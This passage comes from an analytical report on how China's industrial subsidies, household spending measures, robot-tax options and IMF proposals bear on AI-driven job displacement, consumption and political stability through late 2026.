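Winning in court also takes time. The Yantai company began dismissing its cashier in September 2024, and news of the final judgment came more than two years later. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, says in Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) that the state lacks both the capacity and the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. Guang Li, an employment lawyer, says in the same report that the laws themselves are in some respects more protective than Germany's. Both can be right, because strong legal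 rights help only workers who can afford to pursue a claim.

### New spending on households

Compensation for dismissal replaces lost income for a few people. To raise spending across the economy, the government has to pay or insure many more people. The table lists the government's main new measures at 2025 rates, with the earlier estimate of industrial policy for comparison.

| Measure | Billion yuan a year | % of 2025 GDP |
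|---|---|---|
| Trade-in subsidies for cars, appliances and other consumer goods | 300 | 0.21 |
| Childcare payments, central government's share | about 90 | 0.06 |
| Increase in the minimum rural pension | about 43 | 0.03 |
| All three | about 433 | 0.3 |
| All industrial policy, IMF estimate | about 5,600 | 4 |

Industrial policy costs about 13 times as much as these measures together. This comparison is somewhat unfair because it counts only new measures for households but all support for firms. China also spends 5.4 percent of GDP on pensions, more than on industrial policy. But workers and their employers pay most of that through contributions of about 5 percent of GDP, so pensions mainly move money from working households to retired ones.

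Trade-in subsidies are the largest item. In 2025 a household replacing an old washing machine could get 20 percent off a new one, up to 2,000 yuan. If a family was going to buy a 4,000-yuan machine anyway, the state pays 800 yuan of the price and the family can spend or save that money. A family that buys a year early will not buy next year. As with the robot grants, officials can't tell which purchases the subsidy caused. Much of the benefit also goes to manufacturers. A rural pensioner with 3,000 yuan a year gets little from a discount on goods that cost more than a year's income.

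In 2025, the government began paying parents a childcare subsidy of 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three. Parents receive it in cash and can spend it on anything. For a family of three with average incomes, the payment adds just under 3 percent to household income.

The minimum rural pension rose by 20 yuan a month in 2025, to 143 yuan. About 180 million people draw this kind of pension, so the increase cost about 43 billion yuan. Each recipient gets an extra 240 yuan a year, too little to change how much their children save to support them.

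People in flexible employment have gained least. The October guidelines encourage them to join the pension scheme for urban employees and call for a larger trial of work-injury insurance for couriers and drivers. The injury insurance is worthwhile, but it doesn't replace income lost when orders fall. The pension scheme is expensive to join. On a contribution base of 5,000 yuan a month, an employee pays 400 yuan and the employer adds 800, while a self-employed courier pays 1,000 alone. If the state paid 400 yuan of that, it would cost 480 billion yuan a year for every 100 million people, or about 0.3 percent of GDP. That is as much as all three measures in the table combined, and much less than the IMF wants to take from industrial policy.

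The government also pays one percentage point of the interest on some consumer loans, which saves a household 500 yuan a year on a loan of 50,000 yuan. It pays 1.5 points on firms' equipment loans.

### The IMF's proposal

In February 2026 the IMF proposed a larger package that would cut industrial policy by about 2 percent of GDP over several years and spend more on social insurance and on homes that developers have sold but not finished. For 2026, its staff recommended the following changes.

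| Change | % of GDP | Billion yuan, at 2025 GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pensions for rural and other residents outside the employee scheme | +0.4 | 560 |
| Better medical insurance | +0.1 | 140 |
| Better unemployment insurance | +0.1 | 140 |
| Higher minimum income support | +0.1 | 140 |
| Higher child assistance | +0.1 | 140 |
| Lower social insurance contributions | +0.3 | 420 |
| Resolving unfinished homes | +0.9 | 1,260 |
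| Lower industrial subsidies | −0.4 | −560 |
| Less off-budget public investment | −0.8 | −1,120 |
| Net increase in support | +0.8 | 1,120 |

The first year's subsidy cut is only a fifth of the eventual cut, and two-thirds of the savings come from public investment. IMF staff also want stronger unemployment insurance and job programmes for workers at firms that close when support ends.

The whole package could raise consumption by about 4 points of GDP over five years, according to *How China's Economy Can Pivot to Consumption-led Growth* (Garcia-Macia, 2026). If households did all the extra spending, their consumption would rise from 40 percent of GDP to about 44 percent, closing a fifth of the gap with the OECD average.

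The separate estimates behind this total are rough, and the direction of the effects is much better supported than their size. The staff report suggests that giving urban registration to 100 million migrants would raise consumption by 1 percent of GDP. Garcia-Macia's article, published the same month, gives 0.6 percent for 200 million migrants. For doubling social spending in rural areas, the report gives an increase of 1.8 percentage points of GDP and the article gives 2.4.

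Chinese officials agreed that consumption should rise but rejected most of the IMF's proposals for raising it. They told the IMF that social spending should grow only as the economy and public finances allow, and that better jobs and incomes are the most effective way to get people to spend. They said they would cut subsidies that conflict with national priorities but keep supporting new priority sectors, which include robots and AI. They also said the IMF overstates total subsidies because unlisted firms receive relatively less than listed ones. The IMF acknowledges that they could be right, but notes that its figure leaves out other support, such as cheap equity from state funds.

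The appeal to fiscal caution is hard to reconcile with other parts of the reply. In the same consultation, officials called government debt reasonable, at 68.7 percent of GDP in 2024, and fiscal risks manageable. The IMF's broader measure, which includes borrowing by local government companies, was 117 percent that year. The IMF's figure is good reason to worry about permanent new pension promises, but it is equal reason to worry about industrial policy, which has cost about the same share of GDP for years.

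The officials' point about jobs is stronger, because a secure job raises a family's spending more than an extra 240 yuan of pension does. But that point is also an argument against paying firms to buy machines that barely cut costs.

### What 2,000 yuan a person would do

Two percent of China's 2025 GDP is 2.8 trillion yuan. Shared equally among 1.4 billion people, that is 2,000 yuan each a year, or 4.6 percent of the average income in the household survey. For a rural pensioner on 3,000 yuan a year, it would be an increase of two-thirds.

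The effect on consumption depends on how much of the money people spend.

| Spent per 100 yuan paid out | When this might apply | Extra consumption, trillion yuan | % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A one-off payment that many people save | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 67 | Households spend it like their other income | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 90 | The money goes mainly to poor households | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 180 | Better insurance also leads people to save less of their own income | 5.0 | 3.6 |

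The last row uses the IMF's estimate that doubling social spending in more rural regions costs 1 percent of GDP and raises consumption by 1.8 percent. Consumption can rise by more than the government spends because a family that no longer fears a hospital bill can also spend some of the money it was saving. Doubling the size of the programme would probably less than double the gain, since the first improvements to a limited system are likely to matter most. A range of 1.3 to 2.5 percent of GDP seems reasonable for money spent mainly on pensions and health insurance.

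Households would also lose some income, because part of the present support to firms ends up as wages and dividends. If households now receive 30 of every 100 yuan of support and spend 20 of those 30, the figure in the second row falls from 1.3 to 0.9 percent of GDP. But the IMF estimates that China loses about 2 percent of GDP to misdirected labour and capital, and halving industrial policy might recover some of that over time.

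Even the highest figure in the table closes less than a fifth of the gap with the OECD, though it is many times the estimated effect of subsidised robots.

### The case for and against a robot tax

Some people would go further and tax robots. Bill Gates proposed in 2017 that governments tax a robot at a similar level to the worker it replaces. South Korea reduced its tax breaks for automation equipment the same year. The press called this the world's first robot tax, although it only made a subsidy smaller. China has no robot tax.

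The best argument for a tax on automation is that China's present rules favour machines. Employers pay social insurance contributions of roughly a quarter of wages, so a worker on 80,000 yuan a year costs a firm about 100,000. A firm pays no contributions on a robot and may get a grant and an immediate tax deduction for buying it. In the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, the tax also makes each firm take account of the sales that other firms lose when it replaces workers.

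A 10 percent tax would have a modest effect. In the earlier example, it would raise the yearly cost of an unsubsidized robot from 71,300 yuan to about 75,600, stopping only purchases that save between those amounts in yearly wages. Ending a 20 percent grant raises the yearly cost from 62,700 yuan to 71,300, twice as large a change, and saves public money.

The tax would also raise very little. The robots that factories installed in 2025 cost about 100 billion yuan, so a 10 percent tax would raise about 10 billion yuan, or 7 yuan a person, even if firms bought as many robots as before. Gates's version would raise more. If employer and employee contributions on one worker came to 28,000 yuan a year, and firms paid that on each of the 2.4 million robots in use, the state would collect about 67 billion yuan a year, or 0.05 percent of GDP. But the yearly cost of the example robot would rise to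 over 99,000 yuan, and a firm would buy it only if it did nearly all of one person's work.

It is also hard to define a robot for tax purposes. China's official production count already seems to include simpler machines that the International Federation of Robotics leaves out. Firms would have good reason to buy equipment just outside the tax office's definition. With AI software, there may be no machine to count. A 10 percent tax on a 10,000-yuan AI service would be 1,000 yuan, too little to change many decisions about replacing a worker who costs 100,000 yuan.

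A robot tax would also apply to machines that greatly cut costs, including those that China will need when its workforce shrinks. It would make exporters less competitive, though rebalancing involves some loss of exports. Ending purchase grants would avoid most of these difficulties. Firms would stop buying only the robots that do not pay for themselves without public money, and officials would not need to identify those robots in advance.

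### Other ways to share the gains

A tax on profits covers gains from robots, software and everything else, so the government does not have to define any of them. China's corporate income tax brings in roughly 4 trillion yuan a year at a standard rate of 25 percent, so each extra percentage point would raise around 160 billion yuan, 16 times as much as a 10 percent robot tax. A higher rate might lead firms to invest less or move profits elsewhere. The state could instead withdraw some of the tax benefits for favoured firms, which the IMF values at about 1.5 percent of GDP. IMF staff also recommend stronger taxes on capital and a more progressive tax on labour income. Most Chinese workers earn too little to pay income tax, so they would gain only if the government spent the extra revenue on them.

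State-owned firms are a more direct source of funding. They earned a little over 4 trillion yuan before tax in 2024. If they paid an extra tenth of their after-tax profits into pension funds, that would be about 0.2 percent of GDP, more than a third of what the IMF thinks doubling rural pensions would cost. Managers would object that they need the money to invest, though that objection is weaker when returns on investment are falling. Some state firms also carry heavy debts, and pensions need steady funding, while profits vary from year to year.

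Making labour cheaper would reduce firms' incentive to replace workers with robots. Cutting employers' social insurance contributions by 10 percentage points of pay would save about 8,000 yuan a year on a worker earning 80,000, close to the 8,600 that a 20 percent grant saves on a robot. Pension contributions of 24 percent of pay raise about 5 percent of GDP, so a 10-point cut would cost roughly 2 percent of GDP, as much as the IMF's entire proposed cut in industrial policy. Couriers and other people without an employer would not benefit.

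Training costs less and has wide support, and the October guidelines encourage courses for graduates, migrant workers and the unemployed. But workers over 45, the people most at risk, took no extra training where robots spread. Courses also can't create vacancies, and some people with AI trainer certificates are already disappointed with them.

The labour economist Cai Fang proposes acting earlier, while the technology is being developed. In *Steering AI to Create More and Better Jobs* (2025), he argues that firms can raise productivity without reducing labour, that productivity is not the only purpose of innovation, and that law and policy should steer developers away from the goal of replacing workers. Wei Qijia, a researcher at a state planning institute, writing in Yicai Global, proposes the narrower step of regulating job losses that bring no corresponding social benefit. Machines that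 cause such losses are what Acemoglu and Restrepo call so-so technologies.

Such uses are hard to tell apart before firms adopt them. A customer service chatbot might replace 50 people and answer badly, or free them to handle harder cases. The company may not know which until it has tried the chatbot. City officials know less than the company, and their superiors judge them partly on how quickly AI spreads. Risk assessments could still help with large, visible projects such as a city's driverless taxi fleet. Officials already decide how many of these vehicles to allow, and they can slow the expansion if drivers are not finding other work.

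## What this means for China's AI strategy and political stability

Beijing could cut its support for industry and pay households more, but so far it has done little of either, even though its leaders know that demand is weak. In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee listed insufficient demand among the country's problems in its proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan (translated by Georgetown University's CSET as *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party*, 2025). In the full plan, which followed in March 2026, officials went further and called the contradiction between strong supply and weak demand "acute" (English version in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*).

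The plan also contains a promise that the household consumption share will "increase markedly", but none of its 20 numerical indicators measures consumption. Eight indicators are binding, including those for grain and energy capacity. Those for unemployment and household income are only "anticipatory", meaning that the government expects the outcomes but does not guarantee them.

The income target is for household income per person to grow in step with GDP. If officials meet it exactly, household income stays at about 60 percent of GDP, and the consumption share can rise only if families save less. Raising consumption from 40 to 45 percent of GDP would mean cutting the household saving rate from a third to a quarter. Better social insurance is the most promising way to do that, but it is also the area where Beijing has been most cautious about spending.

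### Security as a reason to favour producers

China's leadership has reasons for supporting industry that don't appear in household income statistics. Five-year plans used to put growth first, but now give economic security equal priority, according to Chatham House's *China's Five-Year Plan bets on a risky new direction* (2025). Officials don't state in either the proposal or the plan that they accept a lower household share in exchange for automation. That they accept this is an inference from what they chose to measure and fund, and four strategic aims make it plausible.

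Rivalry with the United States is the most commonly cited reason for China's support of AI. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, that China had to "win superiority" in AI, according to the official summary in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The tools he named included tax, fiscal policy and government procurement.

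American export controls make the case more urgent. The United States already bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese firms had got around the ban by renting them in other countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports new rules to stop this. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule took effect on 19 November. China's planners had already called for "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and basic software.

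The military uses many of the same technologies. The plan includes speeding up the development of unmanned and "intelligent" combat forces and helping the armed forces adopt civilian technology. Factories that make motors, batteries and sensors for delivery robots can also make them for military drones.

Security of supply is the fourth aim. The planners want back-up capacity for key industries, and they want manufacturing to make up an "appropriate" share of the economy. Robots were an early example of this concern. A decade ago China imported nearly three-quarters of the robots it installed, and Grant-Chapman and colleagues write that the push for domestic robots began because leaders saw this dependence as a weakness.

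### Which subsidies these reasons cover

A subsidy is justified on strategic grounds if, without it, China would lack something it needs and could not buy in a crisis. Some subsidies meet this test much better than others.

| Support | Strategic case |
|---|---|
| Research on AI chips, machine tools and precision parts | Strong, because foreign governments already restrict supply |
| Chip plants that cost more to run than buying abroad | Strong, up to the capacity that essential users need |
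| Grants for Chinese robots in car plants | Some, because foreign makers supplied more than two-thirds of these robots in 2024 |
| Grants for Chinese robots in metalworking or clothing | Weak, because Chinese makers already supplied at least 85 percent |
| Grants for any robot, including foreign ones | Weak, because they can increase imports |
| Vouchers for office AI | Weak, though they bring Chinese model makers some customers |
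| Cheap land for more solar factories | None, because capacity is already several times domestic demand |

The subsidies with a strong case need not cost much. China spends 2.8 percent of GDP, or about 3.9 trillion yuan, on research and development, and the plan aims to increase that spending by more than 7 percent a year. If the state paid for the whole of the first year's increase, it would spend about 275 billion yuan, a twentieth of the IMF's estimate for all industrial policy.

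The best objection is that research alone doesn't build an industry. Robot makers learn by selling robots, and a factory that makes ordinary goods in peacetime can switch to military ones. The estimate that shipbuilding subsidies returned 18 yuan of profit for every 100 yuan spent leaves out the value of shipyards to the navy, which Beijing may rate highly. The objection is fair for shipyards and possibly for drones, but it is a better argument for paying a few good plants to stay ready than for having five cities each build their own. The planners themselves want industrial policy to become more general, with procedures for ending it.

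### What weak spending does to AI companies

Weak consumption leads Chinese firms to use AI mainly to cut costs, as the economists in Farquharson's survey expect, and this limits what they will pay for it. A tool that replaces a worker on 100,000 yuan a year is worth at most that much to the firm. A tool that helps a firm launch a successful product could be worth far more, but retail sales of consumer goods in October 2026 were only 0.4 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Peng.

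Alibaba, which runs China's best-known online shopping business and a large cloud service, shows how this works inside one company. The figures come from Rao (2026), *Alibaba's Third-Quarter Capital Spending Reaches 50.5 Billion Yuan*.

| Alibaba, July to September 2026 | Billion yuan | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 271.5 | 10% lower |
| Cloud revenue | 61.0 | 53% lower base, see below |
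| AI products sold through the cloud | 17.9 | less than half |
| Revenue of its AI laboratory and apps | 4.4 | about 2.9 |
| Loss of its AI laboratory and apps | 10.5 | 3.4 |
| Capital spending | 50.5 | about 31.5 |

The first two rows give growth rates for Alibaba's total revenue, which rose 10 percent from about 247 billion yuan, and its cloud revenue, which rose 53 percent from about 40 billion. The rest of the company therefore grew by only roughly 2 percent, an imprecise figure because the cloud business also sells to other parts of Alibaba. Online sales of goods across China grew 2.9 percent in the first ten months of 2026, so the shopping business that helps pay for Alibaba's AI is growing about as slowly as its market.

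Alibaba's AI laboratory and apps spent about 3.4 yuan for every yuan they earned. The company blames the larger loss on investment in AI and the cost of running its Qwen app, so weak consumption explains at most part of it. The whole company's free cash flow was minus 34.5 billion yuan, and it raised 80 billion Hong Kong dollars in August by selling new shares.

Faster consumer spending would bring Chinese platforms little extra revenue compared with what they invest. If online goods sales had grown 5 percentage points faster, Chinese shoppers would have spent about 520 billion yuan more in ten months. If platforms kept 4 percent of that in fees and advertising, together they would have gained about 21 billion yuan, less than half of what Alibaba alone invested in one quarter.

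Chip supply is the tighter limit on China's AI companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said the company might lower its long-term computing targets because of the new export controls. He expects cloud revenue to grow 30 to 45 percent next year, slower than now. China's high saving helps AI companies in one respect, by giving them a large pool of money to raise funds from.

### Local budgets and foreign buyers

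Local governments pay for many of the subsidies, and they lose revenue when households spend less. They earn money by leasing land to housing developers, and sales of new homes fell 14.3 percent in the first ten months of 2026, by roughly 1 trillion yuan to 5.86 trillion. If land makes up a third of the price of a home, developers have some 330 billion yuan less to spend on land, which is more than the 200 billion yuan in equipment grants from the central government for the whole year.

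Exports don't make up for the lost tax. A car that sells in China for 100,000 yuan before tax brings in 13,000 yuan of value-added tax, which central and local governments share. The state refunds this tax on most exports, so the same car sold abroad brings in none. Some economists in Farquharson's survey want to use value-added tax to pay for better social insurance. That would be harder if growth keeps coming from exports. They also see a funding gap for retraining. Cities short of money could still announce robot and AI schemes but pay late or approve fewer applicants, as rules like Guangzhou's already allow.

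China's growth also depends on exports, which foreign governments can block. Exports in October 2026 were 28.7 percent higher than a year earlier. At the pace of the first ten months, China will export about 31 trillion yuan of goods this year. If new trade barriers cut that by a tenth, and a third of the lost value would have gone on imported parts, the direct loss would be about 1.5 percent of GDP. That is close to what moving 2 percent of GDP from firms to households might add to consumption. Higher household spending is therefore partly a way to protect factories against lost exports, and a leadership concerned with security might find that more persuasive than the welfare argument.

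### Unemployment and protest

Official unemployment figures show little sign of a threat to stability. The urban rate was 5.1 percent in October, below the plan's ceiling of 5.5 percent, and the rate among migrants with rural registration was 4.8 percent. But migrants who lose their jobs and return to their villages drop out of the urban figures. Employees of firms worked an average of 48.3 hours a week, while about one in six young people looking for work can't find any.

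Protests are much harder to count. The police ministry reported 87,000 public order disturbances in 2005 and then stopped publishing a total. China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong group that collected reports of strikes and workers' protests until it closed in June 2025, recorded 1,794 in 2023 and 1,509 in 2024. Most were about unpaid wages, many of them in construction. The American organisation Freedom House, which counts every kind of protest, recorded 1,392 in the third quarter of 2025, 45 percent more than a year earlier.

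These protest counts rely heavily on social media posts, which censors delete, so a rise can mean more protests, slower censorship or more thorough searching. A protest by a dozen unpaid builders counts the same as a strike by a thousand factory workers. Neither organisation's totals show how many protests were about machines or AI.

Giuntella and Wang found a link between robots and strikes, which suggests that automation can cause unrest, though cities with many robots may also have more workers who post about strikes online. Job losses led to protest during China's export slowdown of 2013 to 2015, and the state reacted quickly. The economists Filipe Campante, Davin Chor and Bingjing Li found that strikes rose more in places where exports slowed more, and that local governments there spent more on policing and social programmes. Beijing was also more likely to replace the local Party secretary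 where strikes exceeded what the slowdown would predict.

The largest job losses in modern China came when state firms shed roughly 30 million workers in the late 1990s and early 2000s, for reasons other than technology. Tens of thousands protested in the north-eastern cities of Daqing and Liaoyang in 2002. The Party kept control, but the economy was growing fast and private firms were hiring. A wave of AI layoffs in 2026 would come in a weaker job market.

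### What people tell surveys

Chinese respondents are among the most positive in the world about AI. In a 2024 survey by the polling firm Ipsos, 83 percent said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, so its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Shujing He, an analyst at the research firm Plenum, told the Associated Press that people who fear being replaced, or have already left traditional jobs, are often eager to try AI businesses of their own.

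Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* traces this apparent enthusiasm to the upheavals of three decades ago, when people learned that they had no choice but to adapt. If that is right, people who give favourable answers about AI may still be quite worried.

Surveys show a loss of confidence in economic prospects. Martin Whyte, Scott Rozelle and Michael Alisky compared national surveys over two decades and found that the share of people who agreed that effort is always rewarded fell from about 62 percent in 2014 to 28 percent in 2023. Most of this decline came before generative AI reached Chinese offices, so AI cannot explain most of it, but AI is arriving when many people already doubt that hard work pays.

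Officials and their advisers have become more worried. Sheehan asked small groups of influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks. Jobs came sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026. In 2025, warnings from China's largest employers about AI and their workforces left a vice premier "shaken", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Semafor's *China tries to balance AI push with job displacement fears*. The official trade union newspaper, Workers' Daily, has warned that 70 million jobs face displacement (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections*). That figure is a warning about exposure and a poor guide to how many people will lose their jobs.

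### Containment or slow erosion

One view is that the state can manage the discontent. The plan includes more neighbourhood "grid management", in which each local staff member watches over a small area, and better handling of petitions and disputes. Local officials also respond to complaints more than outsiders might expect, as they did after the outcry over driverless taxis in Wuhan. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, cites field experiments in which local governments replied to 36 percent of queries in China, compared with 22 percent in the United States.

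The way AI affects work also makes protest less likely. In the 1990s, state firms laid off whole factories at once, and many of the workers were neighbours. When firms use AI to hire fewer graduates, those who miss out are scattered across the country and have no common employer to protest against.

The opposing view is that slow losses of income and status weaken support for the Party even without protests. Eswar Prasad, an economist at Cornell University, expects AI to worsen job growth and harm social stability, according to PBS's *Workers in China worry over being replaced*. Transformer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* points to graduates with good science and engineering degrees. They met the education system's requirements and their families paid for their education, so they have more reason than most to feel cheated if the jobs disappear.

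The evidence on protest favours the first view and the surveys of confidence favour the second, but both can be right. A government can prevent strikes from spreading while families lose faith in the future, save more and spend less. On present evidence this is the more likely outcome, and it would weaken consumption long before it led to protests. The containment view looks weakest where local budgets are shrinking, because the governments in the 2013 to 2015 study reduced unrest by spending money.

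### Three courses

Beijing could keep its subsidies as they are. This would do no harm at first, and chip makers, robot makers and cloud companies could plan on continued support. Later, a slow home market, poorer cities and greater dependence on foreign buyers would hurt the AI effort. A sudden loss of export markets would also do more damage under this policy than under the alternatives.

A second option is to slow adoption in labour-intensive work, and the State Council's October guidelines tend toward this approach. Leading AI companies would lose little, because most of the industries Alibaba names as sources of its cloud growth (AI laboratories, internet firms, car makers, robotics, finance and biotechnology) are not labour-intensive. But productivity would grow more slowly. If AI could cut costs by 5 percent in industries that produce a tenth of GDP, each year of delay would cost about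 0.5 percent of GDP. Clothing and toy makers might also lose orders to cheaper countries. Slower adoption would protect existing wages, but it would not give households any new income.

The third course is to shift a large sum to households, such as the 2 percent of GDP that the IMF wants to take from industrial policy. The effect on AI depends on what Beijing cuts. The identifiable programmes for robots, AI and equipment come to about 0.3 percent of GDP, so the government could keep them all and take the 2 percent from the other 3.7 percent of GDP that goes to industrial policy. But chip and electronics firms also benefit from the general tax breaks and cheap loans, so some would lose support. China could also invest as much in AI as before by lending less abroad. If households spent an extra 1.3 to 2.5 percent of GDP and output and investment stayed the same, the current account surplus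 would fall from 4.2 percent of GDP to between 1.7 and 2.9 percent.

Part of the obstacle is the time reform takes. One economist in Farquharson's survey warns that social security reform could take ten to twenty years, and that falling prices and weak demand could become entrenched before then. Raising the minimum rural pension is much quicker, because it takes only a government decision.

| Course | Signs that Beijing is following it |
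|---|---|
| Subsidies as now | Equipment grants stay near 200 billion yuan; the tax deduction for machines continues after 2027; household income grows no faster than GDP |
| Slower adoption | Cities refuse or delay projects after job-risk assessments; some industries get exemptions from the 70 percent AI target; the government publishes its data on jobs lost to AI |
| Shift to households | Officials set a number for the consumption share; the minimum rural pension rises by hundreds of yuan a month; total support for firms falls |

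The size of pension increases is the easiest sign to check. The IMF's proposed spending of 0.4 percent of GDP would raise the monthly pension by about 260 yuan for each of the 180 million recipients. In 2025 it rose by 20 yuan.

As of December 2026, most signs point to the first course, though some of Beijing's language fits the second. The State Council's five-year employment plan from June orders officials to track the jobs that AI creates and destroys. *China's five-year plan targets AI's impact on jobs* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a political hedge. Farquharson considers the October call for prudence new for such a senior body, but finds that the guidelines strongly favour spreading AI. A rise in urban unemployment above 5.5 percent, or a sharp fall in exports, would put the most pressure on Beijing to change course. The next budget, due at the legislature's annual session in March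 2027, will include new figures for equipment grants and pensions.
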